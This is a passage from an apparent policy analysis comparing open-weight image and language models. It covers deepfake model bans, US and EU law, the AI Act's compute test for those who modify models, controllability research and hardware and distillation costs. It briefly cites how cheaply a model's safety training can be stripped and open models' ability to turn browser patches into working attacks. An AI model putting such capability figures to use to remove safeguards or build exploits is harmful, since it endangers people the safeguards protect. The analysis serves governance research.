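The best evidence of what happened next is a July 2025 report by the news site 404 Media that more than 5,000 of the removed models were available on Hugging Face. That is about 15% of the number of celebrity variants in the earlier count, though the two figures come from different methods. If the comparison is roughly right, most of the variants did not move to Hugging Face, although they may have gone to smaller sites or private groups. The comparison also doesn't show how many people still used the copies. Because a few popular variants can account for much of the use, a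 fall in downloads would measure the ban's effect better than a fall in the number of models.

### Laws against sexual fakes

In the United States, the Take It Down Act, signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including computer-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, websites and apps where users share content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these removal duties.

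The victim has to find the picture before she can ask a site to remove it. If someone who has the model then generates a slightly different picture, she has to send another request because the new one is not an identical copy. The Act does not apply to the model itself, which contains no picture of her that a site could remove.

The European Union has gone further by banning some of the tools. An amendment to its AI Act, which came into force on 27 July 2026, prohibits AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate pictures of identifiable people without their consent. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) divides the ban into three parts, which apply to companies that:

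- put a system on the EU market for the purpose of making such content;
- put a system on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent it;
- use a system to make such content.

Providers have until 2 December 2026 to comply. The second part matters most for general image services because it applies even if the provider never intended anyone to make sexual fakes.

The ban's effect will depend on which measures count as reasonable. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), a law firm's guide to the amendment, lists filtering, refusal training, classifiers for inputs and outputs, and review of finished content, apparently as examples of such measures. A hosted service can use all of them, but most give little protection once the weights are public.

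The ban also covers AI systems, and the Act treats a model as one component of a system. An app with a button for undressing people is clearly a system, but an adapter on a sharing site may not be, because it does nothing until someone loads it into other software. Someone who uses the adapter at home may also fall outside the ban, because the Act's general definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity. Other laws can still apply to the pictures they make, and a regulator or court may read the ban more broadly. As written, though, the ban fits commercial "nudifier" apps better than it fits the variants in the deepfake count.

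*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes a 2025 British bill that would make it an offence to deal in models optimised to produce child sexual abuse material. The offence would apply even if the person was not found with any such images.

### When a modifier takes on a provider's duties

The AI Act separately requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps.

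The Act mentions that fine-tuning can create a new model but doesn't specify when the person who did it becomes a provider. The European Commission (2025) filled this gap with guidelines. A modifier becomes the provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, the Commission uses this test:

modification compute > ⅓ × original training compute

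By a common estimate, training takes six operations per weight per token. A model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens therefore took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. Someone modifying it would cross the threshold at 2.4 × 10²³ operations, the equivalent of training it on another 5 trillion tokens.

If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, she instead uses a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for any other model. For the same 8-billion-weight model, this lowers the limit to about 700 billion tokens. So if a developer doesn't disclose the figure, users who modify its model can take on duties sooner, though still not many of them will.

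The Commission accepts that few modifications meet the test at present. It reasons that someone who uses so much computing has probably changed the model substantially. But many dangerous changes take far less computing, so the test misses them. In the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, the further training on hazardous biology would have had to run 600 times longer to reach a third of the computing used to train the original model. Removing a model's refusals also takes little computing, and merging two models takes almost none.

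Williams and colleagues cite figures showing that the same problem applies to capabilities. In one review of ways to improve a finished model, most methods raised test scores as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

Someone who crosses the threshold has to document only their own changes and data, unless the original model has systemic risk. In that case, they also take on the duties for systemic-risk models and have to notify the Commission. When a customer trains a model on a provider's servers, the provider rather than the customer may count as the modifier. The provider controls the weights, and the guidelines suggest that such control may be an important factor.

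The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the guidelines containing the one-third test are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines do, however, set out how the Commission intends to enforce the Act. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that, since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

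The Commission's AI Office made its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026), it asked about safety, outside testing and monitoring after release in one set of requests, and sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Because the requests went to companies that can be identified and contacted, they don't yet show what the Commission would do about an anonymous uploader.

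### How a licence affects the developer's duties

The Act excuses the developer of an open-source model from some of the paperwork if the model poses no systemic risk and its licence lets everyone use, change and share it freely. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model does not qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemptions if its licence limits use to research, prohibits redistribution or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. Llama's licences require such an agreement for companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so Llama models would not qualify. Developers may still check users before giving them access, provided the checks are for security and don't unfairly exclude people, for instance by country.

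The guidelines are less clear about behavioural-use clauses. One paragraph allows no restrictions on using the model except those on attribution and onward sharing. Another allows restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and don't single out particular groups. A short list of prohibited uses aimed at preventing serious harm would probably be allowed, but a ban on disparaging people might not be.

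A licence can also move the provider's role to someone else. If a developer's licence clearly excludes the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the provider, regardless of how much it changed the model. Meta's terms for the image-reading models in Llama 4 give no rights to companies based in the EU, but let people there use products that include the models. It is uncertain whether these terms exclude the EU clearly enough.

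### Upstream or downstream

The one-third test leaves nearly all duties with the original, or upstream, developer. Williams and colleagues ask whether some of these duties should fall on downstream developers, their term for anyone who modifies another organisation's model.

The case for placing legal duties on upstream developers is mostly practical. There are few of them, and they have money, expertise and detailed knowledge of their models. If they host fine-tuning, they can check customers' identities, monitor training and refuse risky jobs. Before publishing weights, they can test what capabilities a hostile user could add and leave a safety margin for later improvements. Many already do some of this, so a law would mainly affect those that don't.

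An upstream developer can't foresee every change to its model, and most of its controls end when someone downloads the weights. If it is legally responsible for everything that follows, it may forbid all modifications or keep long records of what honest customers do. A regulator that can act only against upstream developers also has no direct power over the person who made the harmful change. Williams and colleagues also describe a loophole in which a developer sets up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the parent company isn't allowed to do.

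Downstream developers know what they changed and why. A company that trains a model on chemical weapons data is better able to foresee harm than the company that published the base model. Legal duties placed directly on downstream developers would let a regulator deal with such a company, and would tell well-meaning developers what to check.

An objection to placing legal duties on developers who modify released models is that there are thousands of them, from students to multinationals, and new rules burden the smallest most. Many lack the information or access to test a model properly, and some weaken its safeguards by accident. Those with bad intentions won't register, so the rules could mainly burden the developers who cause the least harm.

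A third option is to rely on tort law, under which people can claim damages from someone whose carelessness harmed them. This avoids writing rules in advance for harms nobody has seen. But the victim has to show which model produced the harm and what its developer did wrong, and courts develop such law slowly. Williams and colleagues found few verified cases in which a modified model had caused harm, and they suggest this may be partly because the link is hard to prove.

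They recommend guidance for both original developers and those who modify their models, binding duties for the original developers, and close monitoring to see whether modifiers need binding duties too. Any duties on modifiers would apply only when the original model is regulated and the modifier either knowingly changed its safeguards significantly or had other reasons to think the risk had become unacceptable. The modifier would then have to register and show that the modified model is safe enough.

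This test fits the danger better than the Commission's. It would catch someone who deliberately strips the refusals from an advanced model, however little compute that takes, and would treat accidental changes more leniently. But it is harder to apply, because a regulator would have to prove what the person knew, whereas compute can be measured. It would also miss image models too small for the upstream rules to cover, whose images can seriously harm the people they depict.

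Neither test puts the main duty on hosting sites, and Williams and colleagues leave that question for later work. In an opinion piece, *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that the American government's voluntary safety review, which apparently excludes open-weight models, should include them, and that the government should ban any that fail. He argues that a ban could work through hosting sites, because most users get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and these companies are all subject to American law.

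Critics of a ban on dangerous models argue that a published file spreads around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop law-abiding companies and researchers from using it while criminals used copies from abroad. MacCarthy compares this argument to the claim that gun laws disarm only the innocent, and thinks a ban would make dangerous models as unattractive to ordinary users as other goods on the dark web. He concedes that foreign sites would leave a gap and proposes closing it through international agreements, especially with China.

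The comparison with guns is imperfect because model files, unlike guns, can be copied for free. A ban could still deprive most people of a convenient download and of rented hardware, and lack of hardware is the greater obstacle for the largest models. But a model that runs on a laptop doesn't require rented hardware, and people can get copies through file sharing, as they did with LLaMA, which was on BitTorrent a week after Meta began taking applications for access.

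## How the answer differs between image and language models

The same access restriction can block one use of an image generator but allow a similar use of a language model, or the reverse. The difference depends mostly on five factors: what input users control, what hardware the model needs, what another model can learn from its outputs, how good the model has to be for a given use, and how closely open-weight substitutes match it.

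### Small steps and plain instructions

A latent consists of continuous numbers, so a user who can set it can move a face slightly towards a smile, check the result and move it again. Hijack-GAN depends on small steps like these. A user can't adjust a prompt as finely, because it consists of separate words. They can replace "a smile" with "a faint smile", but can't move between the two in arbitrarily small steps.

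Language model users can state a new task in the prompt. Someone who wants to sort patients' letters by urgency can ask for that in one sentence, whereas Hijack-GAN needed a task model and 200,000 labelled faces to make a face generator add glasses. People can therefore do far more with a language model that accepts only prompts than with a face generator that has only a single button.

Image services have reduced this difference by accepting text. OpenAI's service takes prompts and pictures but no latents, so its customers can give plain instructions but can't adjust an image's latents in small steps. People who download an image model can do both. One example is Ideogram 4, an open-weight model released in June 2026. The sample code in DiffSynth-Studio's *Ideogram 4* sets the prompt, seed, number of steps and guidance strength in one line, and the same software can train adapters.

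### How far a prompt reaches

A model may not produce what a user asks for. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) uses definitions from control theory to measure how well prompts control image and language models. A conversation starts from some opening text. The user sends inputs, the model replies, and software measures one property of each reply, such as the formality of a text or the number of cars in a picture.

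The reachable set for an opening contains every value of the property that some sequence of inputs can produce by a given turn. A model is controllable over a range of values if it can reach all of them from every opening. A controllable model can still be badly calibrated. For example, a model that produces formality 0.8 when 0.2 is requested, and 0.2 when 0.8 is requested, can reach both values but doesn't produce the one requested.

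Nobody can try every prompt, so Cheng and colleagues sample them. They divide the property into *N* bins, send *m* random inputs and record which bins come up. To find every bin that comes up with probability *p* or more, and to be wrong with probability at most δ, they need

*m* ≥ max(*N*, ln(δ/*N*) / ln(1 − *p*))

For ten levels of formality, with *p* and δ both at 0.05, the formula gives 104 replies. For one level it gives 59, as in the earlier calculation for picking one suitable image.

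They then repeat the procedure from *k* random openings and keep only the bins that came up from all of them. To find the bins that are reachable from a share of at least 1 − α of openings, they need

*k* ≥ ln(εδ_C) / ln(1 − α)

where ε is the error they will tolerate in the resulting set and δ_C is the chance of exceeding it. With α at 0.1 and the other two at 0.05, *k* is 57. A mistake at any of the 57 openings can spoil the result, so each one needs a much smaller δ. Lowering δ to 0.0005 raises *m* to 194, and the whole test then takes about 11,000 replies for an overall confidence of about 92%. The method needs no weights, so an outsider could run it on a hosted service.

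In the main language test, Cheng and colleagues asked three models with three or four billion weights for stories of a given formality, and told them after each attempt whether the story was too formal or too informal. Without examples, none of the models could cover the whole range of formality within five turns. With five examples in the first prompt, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B couldn't. The feedback often made the models overshoot.

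Examples also seemed to matter more than size. Qwen3-4B typically missed the requested level by 0.09 with examples, while a Qwen model with 14 billion weights missed by about 0.25 without them. Choosing levels at random would miss by 0.33 on average.

The image models were asked to draw between 0 and 20 objects of one kind on a white background, and an object detector counted the results. The best model, FLUX-s, drew more objects when asked for more, but it was typically off by 3.52 objects. The image models were worse at putting an object in a requested corner, and prompts couldn't control colour saturation at all. The language model Gemma3-4B, by contrast, was almost perfectly calibrated when asked for an odd or even number or for a text of an exact length.

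The image and language models were given different tasks, so comparing them doesn't show that language models are easier to control in general. The image-counting test also started from an empty opening every time, so it measured only what the models could reach from that starting point.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that control is fragile and depends heavily on the model, the task and the prompt. Their guarantees hold only for the prompts, openings and measurement that the tester chose. Those prompts rarely produce values outside the estimated set, but a better prompt might produce them easily. Before the formality test, Cheng and colleagues checked by hand that some prompt could produce each level they would ask for.

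A developer can't treat users' poor control over an image model's output as a safeguard, because anyone can change a picture's saturation afterwards in a photo editor, and someone with the weights can use ControlNet to control where an object appears.

### Memory and training costs

Open-weight image models are much smaller than the largest open-weight language models. The table combines figures from Ideogram, a University of Virginia guide to image generation, and Willison's *Qwen-Image* (2025) with published figures for the language models.

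| Model | Makes | Weights | Memory or file size |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 [klein] 4B | Images | 4 billion | About 13 GB, or 6 GB quantised |
| Ideogram 4 | Images | 9.3 billion | About 19 GB at two bytes per weight |
| Qwen-Image | Images | 20 billion | 54 GB download |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | Images | 32 billion | About 64 GB, or 18 to 20 GB at four bits |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | Images | 80 billion | About 160 GB at two bytes per weight |
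| Llama 3.1 405B | Text | 405 billion | 810 GB, or 405 GB at one byte per weight |
| Kimi K3 | Text | 2.8 trillion | About 1,560 GB, mostly at four bits |

A gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory can hold the image model FLUX.2 [dev] at four bits per weight. The memory figures for that model seem to leave out Mistral Small, the language model that processes its prompts, so the card may have to load the two in turn. The language model Kimi K3 needs about 80 times as much memory as FLUX.2 [dev]. AMD suggests running it on eight of its MI355X chips, which have 288 gibibytes each. Even the older DeepSeek v3 needed eight chips, which cost a total of $256,000 in early 2025, according to Solaiman and colleagues.

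The hardware gap between image and language models is wider for training. Fine-tuning all of Llama 3.1 405B is reported to take 3.25 terabytes of memory, or about eight bytes per weight. At the same rate, FLUX.2 [dev] would need about 260 gigabytes, which fits on four H100 chips, and Kimi K3 would need 22 terabytes, or about 280 chips. These are rough estimates, and adapters need much less memory for both models. DreamBooth, which changes the whole image network, took five minutes on one chip.

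Hardware requirements therefore slow down people who want to modify the largest language models but have little effect on those modifying image models. Most uses of language models don't need the largest model, though. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card perform as well as the best models did a year or less earlier.

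Renting also helps, because customers who pay for a model through an API don't have to own any chips, though the host can see what they are doing. The UK's AISI gave models a simulated corporate network to attack, with an allowance of 100 million tokens per attempt. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a full attempt at the developers' own API prices cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

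### What a picture and an answer teach

An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains over three million numbers, and a student diffusion model can train on it at every level of noise. The image shows the pose, the lighting and the brushwork together. A language model's answer of 1,000 tokens gives a student only 1,000 predictions to learn from. Any model could have predicted many of those tokens, and the answer may leave out the reasoning that led to it.

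Providers of language models can hide a model's reasoning traces, but an image provider has nothing similar to withhold. The published results fit this pattern. A student model trained on images edited by GPT-4o came close to GPT-4o on one benchmark, while the best language student trained on DeepSeek R1's full traces answered half as many exam questions correctly as R1. The comparison is indirect because the benchmarks and starting models differed.

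A single picture still teaches a student little about following instructions. The dataset that taught Janus-Pro to edit contained 91,000 pictures.

The cost of collecting that many varies with the provider, but price alone does not protect either kind of model from a determined buyer. At the late September 2026 prices listed in Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, 91,000 pictures would cost about $19,200 from OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst at its highest setting, but only $910 from Meta's Muse Image. That is 21 cents a picture from Sunburst and one cent from Muse Image. The replies that Zhang and colleagues collected from GPT-5.4 mini cost 1.7 cents each.

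### How good the model has to be

Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in October 2022, ranks last of the 165 models on the Artificial Analysis image leaderboard. The leaderboard gives each model an Elo rating based on which of two pictures people prefer. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 455 points and the best open-weight model has 1,035. By the standard Elo formula, people would prefer the newer model's picture about 97% of the time.

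Yet the old model was still popular in early 2025, and a sexual fake can hurt the person it shows even if the hands are wrong. A developer that withholds a better image model therefore prevents few fakes of this kind. It may prevent some, since deepfake uploads jumped when a better open-weight model came out. Other abuses need better images. A forged invoice, for instance, needs legible text, which older image models can't draw reliably.

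Some misuse of language models also needs little ability from the model. A small model from years ago can write spam or insults. But the newest models are clearly better at hacking. AISI tested models on a simulated attack that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model at hacking when AISI tested it, matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

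Its successor, GLM-5.3, gained new abilities within a few months. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that it had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them as updates. Someone with only a weak model can't do this, so withholding the strongest language models can delay such attacks until an open-weight model catches up.

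### How far behind the substitutes are

One way to measure that delay, used in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), is to find the first closed model that scored at least as high as a new open-weight model and count the time between the two releases. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4 on a general index of language-model ability. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, was well ahead of both, with 60 points against 51.

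Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the closed ones on average since January. The average gap on its index, which combines many tests, was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

How far open-weight models lag depends on the task. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking tests. Open-weight models were about seven months behind at following the assembly of IKEA furniture in photographs. Interconnects adds that such comparisons are incomplete because they run every model in the same simple set-up, while developers train their models to work inside particular coding tools. The gap may be larger or smaller for customers who use those tools.

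Developers' own figures can look quite different. In August, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on one benchmark for finding known security flaws, which the company ran itself, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

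Z.ai first limited access to GLM-5.3 to selected security partners in controlled environments. By October, Epoch AI counted it as an open-weight model. This resembles the staged release that Casper and colleagues suggest studying, and it shows that a developer of open-weight models can also see a reason to delay releasing the weights.

The same counting method can be applied to Artificial Analysis's ratings of image models. Each row below starts from a model that was the best open-weight model on the list when it came out.

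| Open-weight model | Released | Rating | First closed model rated at least as high | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [dev] | August 2024 | 841 | Midjourney v6, December 2023 | 8 months |
| Qwen-Image | August 2025 | 888 | FLUX.1 [pro], August 2024 | 12 months |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | September 2025 | 944 | GPT Image 1, April 2025 | 5 months |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | November 2025 | 1,000 | GPT Image 1, April 2025 | 7 months |
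| Qwen-Image-2.1 | September 2026 | 1,035 | Nano Banana Pro, November 2025 | 10 months |

The last figure could also be 12 months, because Seedream 4.0, from September 2025, has 1,028 points and the ratings are uncertain by about ten points. The best closed model has 1,195, so people would prefer its picture to Qwen-Image-2.1's about 72% of the time.

By these two measures, open-weight image models are further behind closed models than open-weight language models are. The longer lag gives limited protection against misuse, since most people who want to misuse an image model don't need the best one. It matters more to honest users, such as a designer who wants the latest image quality in a model she can train on her own style.

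### What stays possible at each level

The table compares image and language models. "Inferred" marks a cell where researchers tested the method only on downloadable models, where the cost was calculated rather than measured, or where the conclusion comes from reasoning alone.

| Access | Image models | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Published outputs only | Train a new generator on the pictures; for faces, about a week on eight chips (inferred) | Train a student on published replies; under $100 for Alpaca's training, but mainly for style |
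| Hosted app | Prompt, edit and select; about 59 attempts for a feature that 5% of pictures have (inferred) | State a new task in the prompt for the price of a subscription, unless the model refuses (inferred) |
| API with finished outputs | Automate the search, or collect 91,000 pictures for a student at $910 to $19,200 (inferred) | Collect 10,000 replies for a student at $173, with small and uneven gains |
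| API with latents or token probabilities | Edit generated faces after at least 200,000 queries for each attribute (inferred) | Steer with a small tuned model; 40 cents to $3.77 for an answer that normally costs three cents (inferred) |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Teach the model a new subject from about 20 pictures, where a provider offers this (inferred) | Train for a permitted task, starting with about 50 examples; the result lasts until the provider retires it |
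| Weights | Teach an older model a new subject in five minutes on one chip | Remove a 70-billion-weight model's safety training for under $200; the largest models take eight big chips just to run |

### Models that make both text and pictures

Many image generators now contain a language model. In Qwen-Image-2.0, from February 2026, a model with eight billion weights that can read text and pictures interprets the request, and a diffusion network with seven billion draws the result (*Qwen-Image-2.0* reference page). Other models, such as Janus-Pro, use a single network to write text and draw pictures. Janus-Pro did poorly in HKU Business School's evaluation of diffusion models and language models that draw (*AI Image Generation Evaluation Results Released*).

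Several of the comparisons above change when one model handles both language and images. A user can explain in words an unfamiliar visual task, such as redrawing a floor plan for someone in a wheelchair, and the language part may interpret it correctly even if the developer never planned for it. If the model writes a text plan for a picture before drawing it, the provider can hide the plan as it hides a reasoning trace, but the picture will still show much of what the plan achieved.

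An autoregressive image model computes a score for each possible next token, or piece of the picture, so a customer who could see and change those scores could in principle use proxy-tuning on the model. OpenAI's sample response to an image request doesn't include these scores.

Models are not consistently getting larger or smaller. HunyuanImage 3.0 has 80 billion weights, but Qwen-Image-2.0 has 15 billion in total and scores higher than its predecessor, whose diffusion network alone had 20 billion. Combined image and language models could therefore stay small enough for people to run on ordinary hardware, or grow until only companies can run them.

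The developer of a combined model also has to make one release decision for very different risks. If it withholds the weights because the model is good at hacking, it also withholds the image generator, even though much older models are enough to make most sexual fakes. Publishing the weights so that illustrators can use the image generator would also release the hacking ability.
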